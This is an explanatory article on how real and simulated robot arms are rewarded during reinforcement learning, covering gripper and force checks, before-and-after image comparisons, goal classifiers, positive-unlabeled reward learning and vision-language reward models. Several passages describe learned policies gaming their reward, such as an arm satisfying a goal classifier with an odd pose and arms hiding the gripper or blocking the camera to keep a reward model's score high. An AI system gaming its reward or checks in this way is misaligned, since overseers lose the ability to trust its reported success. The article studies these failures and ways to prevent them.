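Software can calculate a real gripper's position from the arm's joint angles, but it cannot locate the object this way. Ibarz and colleagues point out that if an engineer has to write a program that finds the object in camera images just to compute the reward, much of the benefit of learning directly from images is lost.

Grasping avoids most of this difficulty. The gripper either holds an object or doesn't, and it can act as the sensor. After a success, the arm can drop the object back into the bin for the next attempt. This is probably one reason laboratories could run hundreds of thousands of grasping attempts before they could do the same with other skills.

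### Gripper opening and force

The simplest check is the gap left between the fingers after the gripper closes.

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues counted a grasp as a success when the gripper's position reading stayed above 1 cm. They ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time for two months, collecting about 800,000 attempts on household and office objects. They trained a network to predict from a camera image whether a given gripper movement would end in a successful grasp, and the arm repeatedly chose the movement with the best prediction. Random movements succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts, and by the end of data collection the success rate was around 70%. In a test with unfamiliar objects, the arm failed in 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 35 for a hand-designed system and 69 for random movements.

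The check often missed successful grasps of thin objects, because the fingers close almost completely around them. Levine and colleagues don't report failed grasps being counted as successes, but this would happen if anything else held the fingers apart, such as the rim of the bin or a bent finger. Their grippers wore unevenly over the months, and if wear had kept one from closing to within 1 cm, the check would have accepted every attempt by that arm. An engineer would probably notice an arm that never failed, but might not notice a finger that jammed once in every 50 attempts.

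Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, used force sensing instead. Their two-armed Baxter robot closed its gripper at a random point and angle on a cluttered table, raised it 20 cm, and then used the gripper's force sensor to label the attempt. Lifting before measuring matters because fingers that close on something fixed to the table, or on an object too heavy to lift, register a force at table height but probably not 20 cm above it.

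The shape of Pinto and Gupta's gripper also helped. Its fingers could close only to 37 mm apart, so they could not press against each other and register a force while holding nothing. The drawback is that the robot could not grip anything narrower than 37 mm.

The force check can still accept an object that hangs by one corner and falls a second later. Pinto and Gupta mention a toy gun that slipped out of an otherwise successful grasp, but they give no error rate for the sensor. Their robot made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours. Random grasps succeeded about 8% of the time, while the trained system lifted 66% of new objects and 73% of familiar ones.

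### Comparing images before and after a drop

Levine and colleagues added a drop test to detect thin objects that the gripper reading missed. After each attempt, the arm moves out of the camera's view and the camera photographs the bin. The arm then tries to drop whatever it is holding, and the camera takes a second photograph. If the gripper was empty, the two images are usually identical.

Kalashnikov and colleagues made this comparison the main source of reward for reinforcement learning. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the images differed by more than a threshold, and each time step before the end carried a penalty of 0.05 to encourage speed. Their paper describes only the image comparison, but Ibarz and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say the check also used the gripper's position reading. Seven arms collected the data over four months. After training on the stored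 attempts and 28,000 new ones, the policy grasped unfamiliar objects in 96% of 714 test attempts.

Kalashnikov and colleagues examined the 28 test attempts that the check had scored as failures and found that 3 were successes. The check had probably missed small objects, which change few pixels. Correcting these errors raises the success rate only from 96.1% to 96.5%, and the researchers conclude that a small amount of noise in the reward didn't prevent the arm from learning a very good policy.

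They don't report reviewing the attempts the check accepted, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Anything else that changes the bin between the two photographs would cause a false positive, such as a ball that is still rolling or a pile that settles, and so would a change in lighting. Ibarz and colleagues found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory switched off for part of the night, which left very dark images in the data. A grasp made just as the lights went out could pass with an empty gripper. For the rest of the night, the check would instead miss successful grasps, because two dark photographs look alike whether or not an object fell.

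Two features of the setup made it hard for the policy to exploit these errors. The policy stopped acting before the photographs were taken, so it could affect the comparison only by leaving something unstable or in motion. The software also rejected movements outside the space above the bin, which Ibarz and colleagues describe as a safety measure. This kept the arm away from anything outside the bin that might have held its fingers apart.

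The best evidence that the policy really grasped objects comes from a bin-emptying test. Kalashnikov and colleagues filled a bin with 28 objects and gave one arm 30 attempts to grasp them and move them to another basket. The arm emptied the bin in two of five trials. A policy that only stirred the objects to make the photographs differ would not have removed any.

The timing of the drop test also helps to reject weak grasps. The policy sometimes lifted one test object, a soft toy octopus, by a leg and ended the attempt. The octopus then slipped out as the arm continued upward, so the attempt counted as a failure. A check made when the policy stopped would have counted it as a success.

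### What 2% false positives do at different success rates

In the earlier example of the odd gripper pose, a few false positives outnumbered an untrained arm's real successes. The same error rate matters much less once the arm is more skilled. Suppose that a check accepts every real success and, at random, 2% of failures:

| Real success rate | Real successes rewarded, per 10,000 attempts | Failures rewarded | Share of rewarded attempts that are real |
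|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 8% | 800 | 184 | 81% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 160 | 93% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 96% | 9,600 | 8 | 99.9% |

In Pinto and Gupta's data, a force sensor labeled 3,245 of 40,287 grasp attempts as successes. Assuming the sensor accepted 2% of failures, about 760 of those labels would have been wrong. The sensor labeled 2,807 of the 7,307 later attempts guided by the trained network as successes, and at the same error rate only about 90 of those labels would have been wrong.

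Random errors of this kind don't make failing the better strategy. If $p$ is the arm's real success rate, its average reward per attempt is

$$p+0.02\,(1-p)=0.02+0.98\,p,$$

which always rises when the arm gets better. The errors slow learning instead, because early in training most of the rewarded examples show the arm doing something useless.

If the false positives instead all come from one behavior, such as jamming the fingers against the bin, training makes that behavior more common, as with the odd gripper pose.

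An engineer can tell random errors from a policy that fools the check by watching a sample of the accepted attempts. If the errors are random, about 33 of 50 accepted attempts would be false when the arm succeeds 1% of the time, but only about one would be false when it succeeds half the time. If the number of false attempts in the sample grows during training, the policy has probably found a behavior that passes the check. Reviewing only the rejected attempts, as Kalashnikov and colleagues did, can't reveal this.

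Combining two checks can reduce false positives or missed successes, but usually not both. Suppose that each check accepts 2% of failures and catches 90% of successes, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for success | Failures accepted | Successes caught | Share real at 1% success | Share real at 20% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 2% | 90% | 31% | 92% |
| Either check passes | 3.96% | 99% | 20% | 86% |
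| Both checks pass | 0.04% | 81% | 95% | 99.8% |

Levine and colleagues added the drop test to catch objects that the gripper reading missed, so they apparently accepted a grasp if either check passed. That was reasonable when random grasps succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. For a task that the arm almost never completes, requiring both checks would be safer, even though it rejects more real successes. This assumes that the checks fail independently. If one behavior can pass both without completing the task, the second check doesn't help.

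Another solution is to start with an arm that succeeds more often. Kalashnikov and colleagues found that purely random actions earned reward too rarely to learn from, so they began with a simple scripted program that succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts. They let the learned policy collect data only after its success rate had reached 50%. Starting this way also makes the rewards more trustworthy. At the assumed 2% error rate, 90% to 96% of the scripted program's rewarded attempts would be real successes.

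### Tags, scales and switches

The gripper's readings are much less useful for opening a door, pouring a liquid or putting an object in a particular place. For these tasks, engineers often add hardware such as motion sensors, tracking markers and scales. Ibarz and colleagues also describe a motion-capture system that used several cameras to track markers and measure how fast a four-legged robot walked.

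Each of these devices measures one physical quantity, so anything else that changes that quantity can fool it. The failures below follow from how the devices work, but they are not published cases.

| Device | What it measures | What would fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor on a door | the angle of the sensor | the sensor coming loose and turning while the door stays shut |
| Motion-capture marker | the position of the marker | the marker falling off and landing near the target |
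| Printed tag read by a camera | the position and angle of the tag | the gripper covering the tag while the software keeps using its last known position |
| Scale under a cup | the force on the scale | the arm pressing on the cup |
| Switch at the target | contact | the gripper or the wrong object pressing it |

An arm that is supposed to pour 100 grams of water into a cup on a scale could produce the same reading by pressing lightly on the cup, because 100 grams of water weighs about 1 newton. The designer can prevent this by reading the scale only after the arm has moved away.

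Zhu and colleagues call many of these options manual and tedious, which is why they trained the image classifier mentioned earlier.

### Stacking with tracked objects

Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten real arms to stack a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way. The objects came in five sets of three, with slanted faces and other awkward shapes. Software tracked the objects' positions to compute the reward, but the policy received only three small camera images and readings of the arm's position, speed and force. The laboratory therefore needs the tracker only for training.

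Lampe and colleagues' definition of success closes several loopholes in earlier stacking rewards. The red object has to be on top of the blue one, within a small tolerance, and the center of the gripper has to be at least 10 cm from the center of the red object, so an arm earns nothing for holding the red object in place. In tests, both conditions have to hold at the end of the 20-second attempt. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), which introduced the task, explains that judging only the end excludes cases where the red object is briefly above the blue one and then falls off. A stack that topples a second later would still count, as would one that appears only because of a tracking error. Lampe and colleagues don't report how often the tracker was wrong.

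They also used intermediate rewards without adding them to the reward for stacking. The arm learned six skills at once, including opening the gripper, lifting the red object and placing it above the blue one. Each skill had its own reward and policy, although the policies shared most of their network. During data collection, a scheduler chose which policies to run and in what order, and every policy learned from all the data.

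The reward for lifting was proportional to the red object's height, so it could in principle reward flipping the object, as in the Lego case. This would affect only the lifting policy, since the policy for the full task earned a reward only for a finished stack with the gripper out of the way.

Learning all six skills raised the success rate of Lampe and colleagues' policy to 86%, from 74% when they trained it on the same stored data using only the reward for the full task. In a simulated version of the task, a policy trained on a single combined reward, like Popov and colleagues', could not learn to stack consistently.

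After about 330,000 attempts, the arms succeeded in only 26% of test attempts. Lampe and colleagues then trained larger networks on the stored data without running the robots, which raised the rate to 92%. Another 70,000 attempts, made while testing different versions, brought it to 96%. The best earlier result on this task was 82%.

In one set of objects, the blue object sometimes has to be turned over before anything can rest on it. The arm turns it over by pushing it against the edge of the basket, and the software ends the attempt if the force on the wrist exceeds 20 newtons. Adding force readings, which are hard to simulate, to the policy's inputs raised its success rate on this set from 43% to 78% and reduced the share of attempts that ended early from 30.2% to 5.6%. Turning the object over was a necessary step toward the stack, and the reward for the finished stack was enough to keep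 it from becoming a shortcut.

### Resets and unattended training

A simulator can reset the scene after each attempt, but in a real laboratory someone or something has to do it. Lampe and colleagues wrote a separate program that moved the objects to random positions between attempts. In the grasping projects, dropping the object back into the bin mostly reset the scene, and walls or sloped sides helped keep objects within reach. Ibarz and colleagues describe two projects that needed manual resets. In one, a person put a hockey puck back after every shot, and in the other, someone carried a walking robot back to its starting point. Both projects stopped after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials because the people doing the resets started to have back pain.

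Some tasks are hard to reset automatically. An arm that practices screwing a cap onto a bottle also has to unscrew it, and an arm that cuts food needs new food each time. Zhu and colleagues mention a laboratory that used a second robot to pick up balls the first had dropped.

Long unattended runs also wear down the equipment. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on the gripper's fingers reduced the success rate of Levine and colleagues' best policy by 5% within 800 grasps on one robot. This wear can also make a fixed threshold, such as a 1 cm gripper opening, less accurate. Ibarz and colleagues recommend checking samples of the data during collection and training models on it early, to catch problems before they affect months of data.

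Training without resets can also make a correct score misleading. Zhu and colleagues simulated a three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a target position and angle. When they trained it without resets, the object stayed close to the target, which suggested that the hand had learned the task. But the policy made large errors when they tested it from other starting positions. Once the object was near the target, it mostly stayed there, so the policy had little practice moving it from anywhere else.

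The measurements were accurate, since the simulator supplied the exact positions, but they came from situations where the task was already nearly finished. To fix this, Zhu and colleagues alternated between two policies. The first tried to bring the object to the target, and the second earned reward for moving it into situations the hand had rarely encountered. The first policy then had to practice from many different starting points, and it learned the task much more effectively.

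## The goal classifier that a robot arm learned to satisfy without doing the task

A script cannot easily check whether a tablecloth is draped smoothly. For a task like this, a person can photograph the finished result and train an image classifier to estimate the probability that an image shows success, as Zhu and colleagues did. The arm then trains with that probability as its reward.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) showed an arm exploiting a reward from a goal classifier. The task was to push a green object onto a red marker. In the published clip, the classifier's output reaches 1.0, meaning certain success, but the object is not on the marker. The arm had moved "in a peculiar way" that the classifier's training images did not include.

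The evidence for this case is one clip and a few sentences in a blog post. Singh does not say whether the arm was real or simulated, how many images the classifier had trained on, or how many training runs ended this way. He also helped develop the repair that the post presents, and he probably picked the clip because it showed the problem clearly. The paper behind the post doesn't include the green object, but it compares classifier rewards with the repaired versions on three real tasks.

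### Images unlike any in the training set

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the standard method. A person collects images of successes and failures, and training adjusts the classifier until it gives high probabilities to the first set and low ones to the second. The reward for reaching the state $s$ is then

$$r(s)=\log p(\text{success}\mid s).$$

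A probability of 1.0 earns 0, the highest reward possible, and a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6.

Training constrains the classifier's output only for images like those in the two sets. The camera images in the real-robot experiments are 84 by 84 pixels with three color channels, or 21,168 numbers each. A few thousand examples therefore leave most possible scenes uncovered, and the classifier could output anything for them.

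An invented example shows how a classifier can fit its examples perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose that two distances describe each image: $x$ from the object to the marker, and $a$ from the arm to the marker, both in centimeters. In the success images the arm has just pushed the object into place, so both are 0. The failure images come from an arm that moved at random and never reached the object, and both distances are about 20. The classifier can separate the two sets by looking only at the arm:

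$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5-0.5a)}}.$$

The classifier gives every success 99.3% and every failure 0.7%. But an arm that moves to the marker without the object also gets 99.3%, and doing so is much easier than pushing the object there.

A larger set of failure images would help only if it included this behavior. Singh and colleagues conclude that the person would have to cover every situation the arm could get into. That is hard to do in advance, because the arm's behavior changes as it trains.

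### Using the policy's own images as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, let the policy supply the failure images. Their method, VICE, needs only examples of success from the person. It then repeats three steps:

1. The arm runs the current policy and stores what happened.
2. The classifier trains to tell the person's success examples from the policy's own experience, all of which counts as failure.
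3. The policy trains to earn more of the reward from the updated classifier.

In the example above, the arm first learns to go to the marker without the object. Images of this behavior then enter the failure set. Since $a$ is now 0 in both sets, the classifier can't separate them by the arm's position and has to use the object's position instead. If it learns the same formula with $x$ in place of $a$, the empty-handed arm scores 0.7%, and only a real push still scores well.

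The classifier has a special form,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $a$ now stands for the action, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses that action in state $s$, and $f$ is the network that training adjusts. Training raises $D$ on the success examples and lowers it on the policy's experience. The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Since $D/(1-D)=e^f/\pi$, this works out as

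$$f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The first term is the learned estimate of success. The second is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, so it encourages the policy to keep trying different ones. Fu and colleagues show that at the end of training $f$ equals the logarithm of the probability of success.

The VICE experiments included a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to push a cylinder to a target, with 10,000 success examples. Over five training runs, VICE left the cylinder an average of 0.09 or 0.11 units from the target, depending on the version. An ordinary classifier, trained in advance with failure images from a random policy, left it 0.25 units away and did not solve the task. A sparse reward for having the cylinder in the target region left it 0.17 units away. The sparse reward came from the simulator and always identified success correctly, but unlike VICE's learned reward,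 it did not rise as the cylinder got closer.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

Ten thousand examples are a lot for a person to photograph, and Singh and colleagues write that VICE usually needs about 50,000 when the classifier works from images. VICE also needs millions of practice steps, because it discards old experience after each update. Singh and colleagues made three changes so that it could run on a real arm.

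The first change was to store all the arm's experience and keep reusing it, both to train the policy and to supply failure images. The second was to accept plain photographs as success examples. The original method also needs the action the arm took in each example, which a photograph doesn't record, so the software fills in an action from the current policy.

The third was to let the arm ask for labels during training. At fixed intervals, the software takes the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question,

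$$k=\arg\max_t\,\log p(\text{success}\mid s_t),$$

and a person answers whether it shows a success. The more usual rule in this kind of labeling is to ask about the images on which the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues tried that and got poor results. An accurate classifier everywhere is more than they need, since the policy can exploit only images that score too high, and those are the ones their rule selects. It would probably have caught the green-object case at the first question, because the odd pose had a score of 1.0.

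When these questions are combined with VICE, a "yes" adds the image to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because every image the arm produces already counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues also tested the questions without VICE, using a classifier that starts with both successes and failures and learns from every answer, but not from the unlabeled images.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

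On the real arm, each task began with 80 photographs of the finished result. The person then answered 25 questions while the arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 while it learned to drape a cloth over a box, and 75 while it learned to put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. Training took about 90 minutes for the mug, four hours for the cloth and three hours for the book. The person labeled fewer than one image in 200.

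| Task | Ordinary classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 10 test attempts. This is enough to separate 0% from 100%, but a policy that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

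The ordinary classifier's three 0% success rates are consistent with exploitation, but an arm that had learned nothing would also have scored 0%, and Singh and colleagues don't report what scores the classifier gave those policies. In simulation, they ran each method five times on pushing a mug, opening a door and picking up a ball, starting from 10 goal images. Policies trained with the ordinary classifier failed in most runs of the last two tasks, but so did policies trained with the simulator's true success signal, which no policy could exploit. The classifier's policies probably failed partly because its output jumped from near 0 to near 1, which gave the arm little guidance. VICE with questions did better than the other methods on door opening, where it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and on picking up the ball. On pushing, VICE did equally well without questions.

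The cloth task produced a second mismatch between reward and result. Singh and colleagues trained one policy with a reward based only on the gripper's distance from its final position, with no measure of the cloth. The gripper moved in a straight line to the right place, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

### Successes that count as failures

VICE labels everything the arm does as a failure, including its successes. At first this hardly matters because the arm rarely succeeds. As the policy improves, a growing share of the examples labeled as failures show the task done correctly.

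In the ideal case the damage is limited. Suppose that the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images, and that a fraction $b$ of the policy images show real successes that look just like the examples. The most accurate output for such an image is then $1/(1+b)$:

| Policy images that show success | Best output for a success | Best output for a failure |
|---|---|---|
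| 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 20% | 83% | 0% |
| 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

The score for a success falls as the arm improves, but it always stays above the score for a failure, so training still favors success.

This fails if the classifier can distinguish the person's photographs from the arm's images by a detail unrelated to the task. If the person took all 80 photographs in the morning and the arm practices in the afternoon, the classifier could separate the two sets by the light alone. Every image from the arm, even those showing success, would then score near 0, and the reward would no longer favor doing the task. With only 80 examples, the classifier could also memorize them. This may be why VICE without questions failed on the mug.

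The questions limit the problem because each "yes" adds one of the arm's own images to the success examples, with the same light and background as the failures. That image also stays in the failure set, but it has much less influence there. By the end of the mug task, the classifier had at most 105 success examples and about 6,200 stored images in the failure set. If training batches draw equally from the two sets, each success example appears about 60 times as often as each stored image.

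Singh and colleagues also blend pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a mix of 70% goal photograph and 30% arm image has the label 0.7. They do this to make the reward rise more smoothly, and it probably also makes single photographs harder to memorize. In simulation, blending helped a great deal with the door and ball tasks and slightly hurt pushing.

### Reward delusions and positive-unlabeled learning

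In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) found a more direct solution to this problem and more examples of exploitation. They trained reward models on simulator images labeled with the true reward, then trained policies against those models. Two of the tasks used a simulated Jaco arm, the same type of arm as in the Lego experiments.

When the arm had to lift a banana-shaped object, it learned to move its gripper out of the camera's view, and the reward model kept predicting a high reward even after the arm had dropped the object. When it had to stack two cubes, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects. Xu and Denil call such errors reward delusions. The cube-stacking case resembles the gripper that hovered in front of the camera in 2017, except that a reward model rather than a person scored the behavior. The policy received positions rather than images, so only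 the reward model depended on the camera.

A common defense is to train several reward models and use their lowest prediction, in the hope that at least one model will be right. Xu and Denil tried this on a simulated walking figure. It helped at first, but the policy soon got worse because none of the models was reliable in the situations the policy had reached.

Their remedy is a second classifier, $D$, that estimates whether an image resembles those with known rewards. The arm earns the predicted reward $r(s)$ only when it does:

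$$\hat r(s)=\begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } D(s)>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training $D$ raises the same problem as VICE. If all of the policy's images are used as negative examples, $D$ eventually learns to reject everything the policy does. Xu and Denil therefore treat those images as unlabeled, a mixture in which any image may be positive or negative. This approach, called positive-unlabeled learning, works if one can estimate $\eta$, the share of positives in the mixture.

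The trick is to write the penalty for the missing negative examples in terms of the data that exist. Let $\ell_0$ be the penalty for calling an image negative, which is $-\log(1-D)$, and $\ell_1$ the penalty for calling it positive, which is $-\log D$. The average of $\ell_0$ over the unlabeled images includes a share $\eta$ of positives that do not belong there. The labeled positives show how large their contribution is, so the method subtracts it:

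$$L=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[\ell_1]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabeled}}[\ell_0]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}[\ell_0].$$

Suppose half of the unlabeled images are positive, and $D$ correctly gives 0.9 to positives and 0.1 to negatives. The loss for labeling an image negative is 2.30 if it is positive and 0.11 if it is negative. The average loss over the unlabeled images is 1.20, and training on that alone would push the outputs for positives down. Subtracting the positives' contribution, 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, leaves 0.05, which is the negatives' contribution.

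A large network can memorize the labeled positives, which makes the subtracted term huge and the total loss negative. Xu and Denil use a version of the loss by Kiryo and colleagues (2017) that sets a minimum for the difference between the last two terms.

With this method, the lifting arm did about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the stacking arm reached the best possible performance, averaged over five runs. Treating the policy's images as negatives worked for a while on stacking and then got worse, as expected when the failure set contains successes. In a related experiment, Xu and Denil measured the memorization directly. They trained a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the policy's attempts, then tested it on held-out expert demonstrations. As training went on, the ordinary version accepted fewer and fewer of these, while still accepting the ones it had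 trained on. The positive-unlabeled version kept accepting both.

The weak point is $\eta$. If it is too low, the classifier labels everything a failure, and if it is too high, everything a success. The right value should also rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it at 0.5 because that worked best on lifting. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) used the same fixed value. The gate may also give no reward to an arm that finds a good but unfamiliar way to lift the object, since $D$ measures familiarity and not success. All of Xu and Denil's results come from simulation, where the labels came from the true reward.

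### Reward classifiers in current real-robot training

Image classifiers are still a common source of reward on real arms, alongside large pretrained models that can score many tasks. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that several later projects build on or compare against. To train the classifier for each task, a person steers the arm by remote control for about five minutes and collects roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. If the classifier makes mistakes, the person collects more images of the kind it got wrong. The classifier usually reaches more than 95% accuracy on test images, and then rewards the arm only for finishing the task.

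HIL-SERL's classifier is close to the ordinary classifier that scored 0% on all three of Singh and colleagues' tasks. Yet the HIL-SERL policies reached 100% on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A computer also started up after the robot had assembled its motherboard, which was a check that did not depend on any classifier.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a person intervenes during training. HIL-SERL begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person then takes over with a hand controller when the arm gets stuck or into trouble. This keeps the arm near situations that the classifier has seen, and the arm would not stay in an odd pose for long. Luo and colleagues did not test how the classifier performs without these interventions.

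*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) notes that a classifier with 95% precision can still make many errors once the arm starts to practice. One reason is that it judges many frames, so a 10-second attempt at 10 frames per second gives it 100 chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failure frames at random, 63% of failed attempts contain at least one accepted frame. Requiring two accepted frames in a row lowers this to about 1%, but neighboring frames look alike, so their errors are not independent and the real gain is smaller.

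Recent projects deal with the remaining false positives either before or during training. *PAKT* (2026) does so before training. The operator holds down a button while the task is complete, which labels those frames as successes and all others as failures. The operator deliberately includes near misses among the roughly 3,000 failure images per task, such as a memory card that is only partly inserted, sits crookedly or touches the wrong slot. These images teach the classifier the distinctions that matter most for insertion, but the classifier then stays fixed, and its training data includes only failures that the operator thought of.

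The 2025 project on suboptimal interventions corrects its classifier during training. Whenever someone relabels a false positive or a missed success, the software adds the image to the training set and retrains the classifier.

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does the same without asking for separate corrections. A person watches the arm and confirms each success, and those frames become positive examples. Every other frame is provisionally labeled a failure. The classifier can also end an attempt and give the reward by itself if its output exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row, but its output alone never makes a frame a positive example. A false positive therefore becomes a failure example instead of a success example that could make the classifier more confident in the error.

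This again labels some successes as failures, because the classifier can end an attempt before the person has confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a positive-unlabeled problem. If the person confirms 80% of successes regardless of how they look, the classifier's scores are too low but in the right order. If the person tends to miss one kind of success, the classifier learns to score that kind lower.

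They tested the method by changing the scene partway through training. When an arm had to push a piece of candy, the updated classifier agreed with the person's confirmations about 96% of the time at the end of training, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, while a fixed classifier fell to about 46%. On a longer task, putting a medicine box away, the updated classifier reached 91% and the fixed one 40%. These figures come from one training run per task, and they measure agreement with the confirmations, which can miss successes. In tests under changed lighting, which measure performance more directly, the full system succeeded in 93% of attempts with the candy and 73% with the box, compared with 70% and 47% for a version without the classifier updates.

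Zhang and colleagues never change stored rewards, so a false positive from the first hour keeps its reward of 1 and continues to influence the policy after the classifier has learned to reject that image. Singh and colleagues' software recalculates the reward with the latest classifier each time it reuses an image, so an exploit stops being rewarded once the classifier rejects it. However, the reward for the same image then keeps changing while the policy is learning from it, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

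## Vision-language models that reward robots for unfinished tasks

A vision-language model can score a task from a sentence such as "put the lid on the pot", without the new photographs a goal classifier needs for every task, because it has already learned from captioned images what lids and pots look like. Training a classifier at least requires collecting examples of the task, but a robot can start training with a vision-language model before anyone has checked how the model scores failures. In experiments published in 2026, the score rose during training, but the robot never finished the task.

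### From a sentence to a reward

The oldest method measures how well a camera image matches the sentence. Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, contain one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and training brings the two lists closer together when a picture and a caption belong to each other. If $v$ is the list for the camera image and $w$ is the list for the instruction, the reward is

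$$r=\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

the cosine of the angle between them. The number reflects the whole picture, so an image of a gripper resting on the handle of a closed drawer can match "open the drawer" nearly as well as an image of an open one.

The scale of the scores is also unreliable. RoboCLIP (2023) scores an attempt by how similar its video is to a video of a demonstration. When Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues tested it on simulated tasks (*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, 2026), its scores for successful videos of the same task differed by up to a factor of 1,000.

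A more direct method is to ask the model whether the robot succeeded. Gumbsch and colleagues give Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the instruction and five frames from the attempt. They tell it to answer 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not, and use the answer as the reward. As with any sparse reward, an arm that never succeeds should never receive one.

A progress score gives the arm feedback before it completes the task. Generative Value Learning, a method from 2024, shows the model a video's frames in random order and has it estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each one. Shuffling forces the model to rely on what each frame shows. If the frames of a successful demonstration were in order, the model could do well just by giving later frames higher numbers.

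The usual test of progress scores has the same weakness. It measures how closely the scores follow the order of the frames in successful demonstrations, and Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass. In their comparison of 27 evaluators, the moment-by-moment scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task, so an arm that stalls halfway could keep receiving higher scores.

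### Making failures out of successful videos

Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because people record them to teach robots by imitation. A reward model could fit most of such a collection by giving every video the top score.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned some of the successes into failures. One technique keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove becomes an example of partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and of complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal. The other technique keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the robot has finished.

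Each example has a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means the robot has met every requirement. Lee and colleagues used another VLM to discard examples whose score did not fit the video. They added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people had scored real attempts, including failures, by a single type of arm. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on a total of 45,072 examples.

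Robometer, another reward model from 2026, also learns from comparisons. It trains on progress targets for single frames and preferences between whole attempts, according to *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026). These preferences are the same kind of data as the raters' choices in Christiano and colleagues' method. Robometer uses one network to output a progress score, a success judgment and a preference.

Training on made-up failures reduced the smaller RoboReward model's error in a test on many robots and scenes. Its scores were off by 0.845 points on average, compared with 1.075 when it was trained without the shortened videos and 1.450 without any made-up failures. On RoboArena's own attempts, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases. Real failures from one type of arm had taught the model to recognize failures on that arm, but not on others.

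Lee and colleagues ran the same test on 22 models, using 2,831 examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, 0.665, compared with 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about robots, came 11th with 0.906, slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen3-VL that RoboReward started from. These figures are averages, and error varied widely between collections of videos. GPT-5's was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another.

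An average error doesn't show whether a model is too strict or too generous, which matters more for training than the size of the error. Suppose attempts are scored from 1 to 5, and half are perfect while the other half achieve nothing. A strict model that gives every perfect attempt a 4 has an average error of 0.5, and so does a generous model that gives a 5 to every fourth failure, if both are otherwise correct. Success still gets the highest score under the strict model, but under the generous one an arm can get the same score by repeating the kind of failure that gets a 5, so training no longer pushes it to complete the task.

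Lee and colleagues then used the models to provide rewards for a real robot arm. They started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations and could occasionally do each task. They trained it with rewards from a person, RoboReward or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and compared the results. Each figure below comes from 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
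| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, training with Gemini's scores added one success in 20 attempts, which could be chance. Gemini's average error on a test of finished recordings was only about a quarter of a point higher than RoboReward's, but the difference in training results was large. Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies (a correlation of 0.83).

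### A rising reward for a nut that never reached the peg

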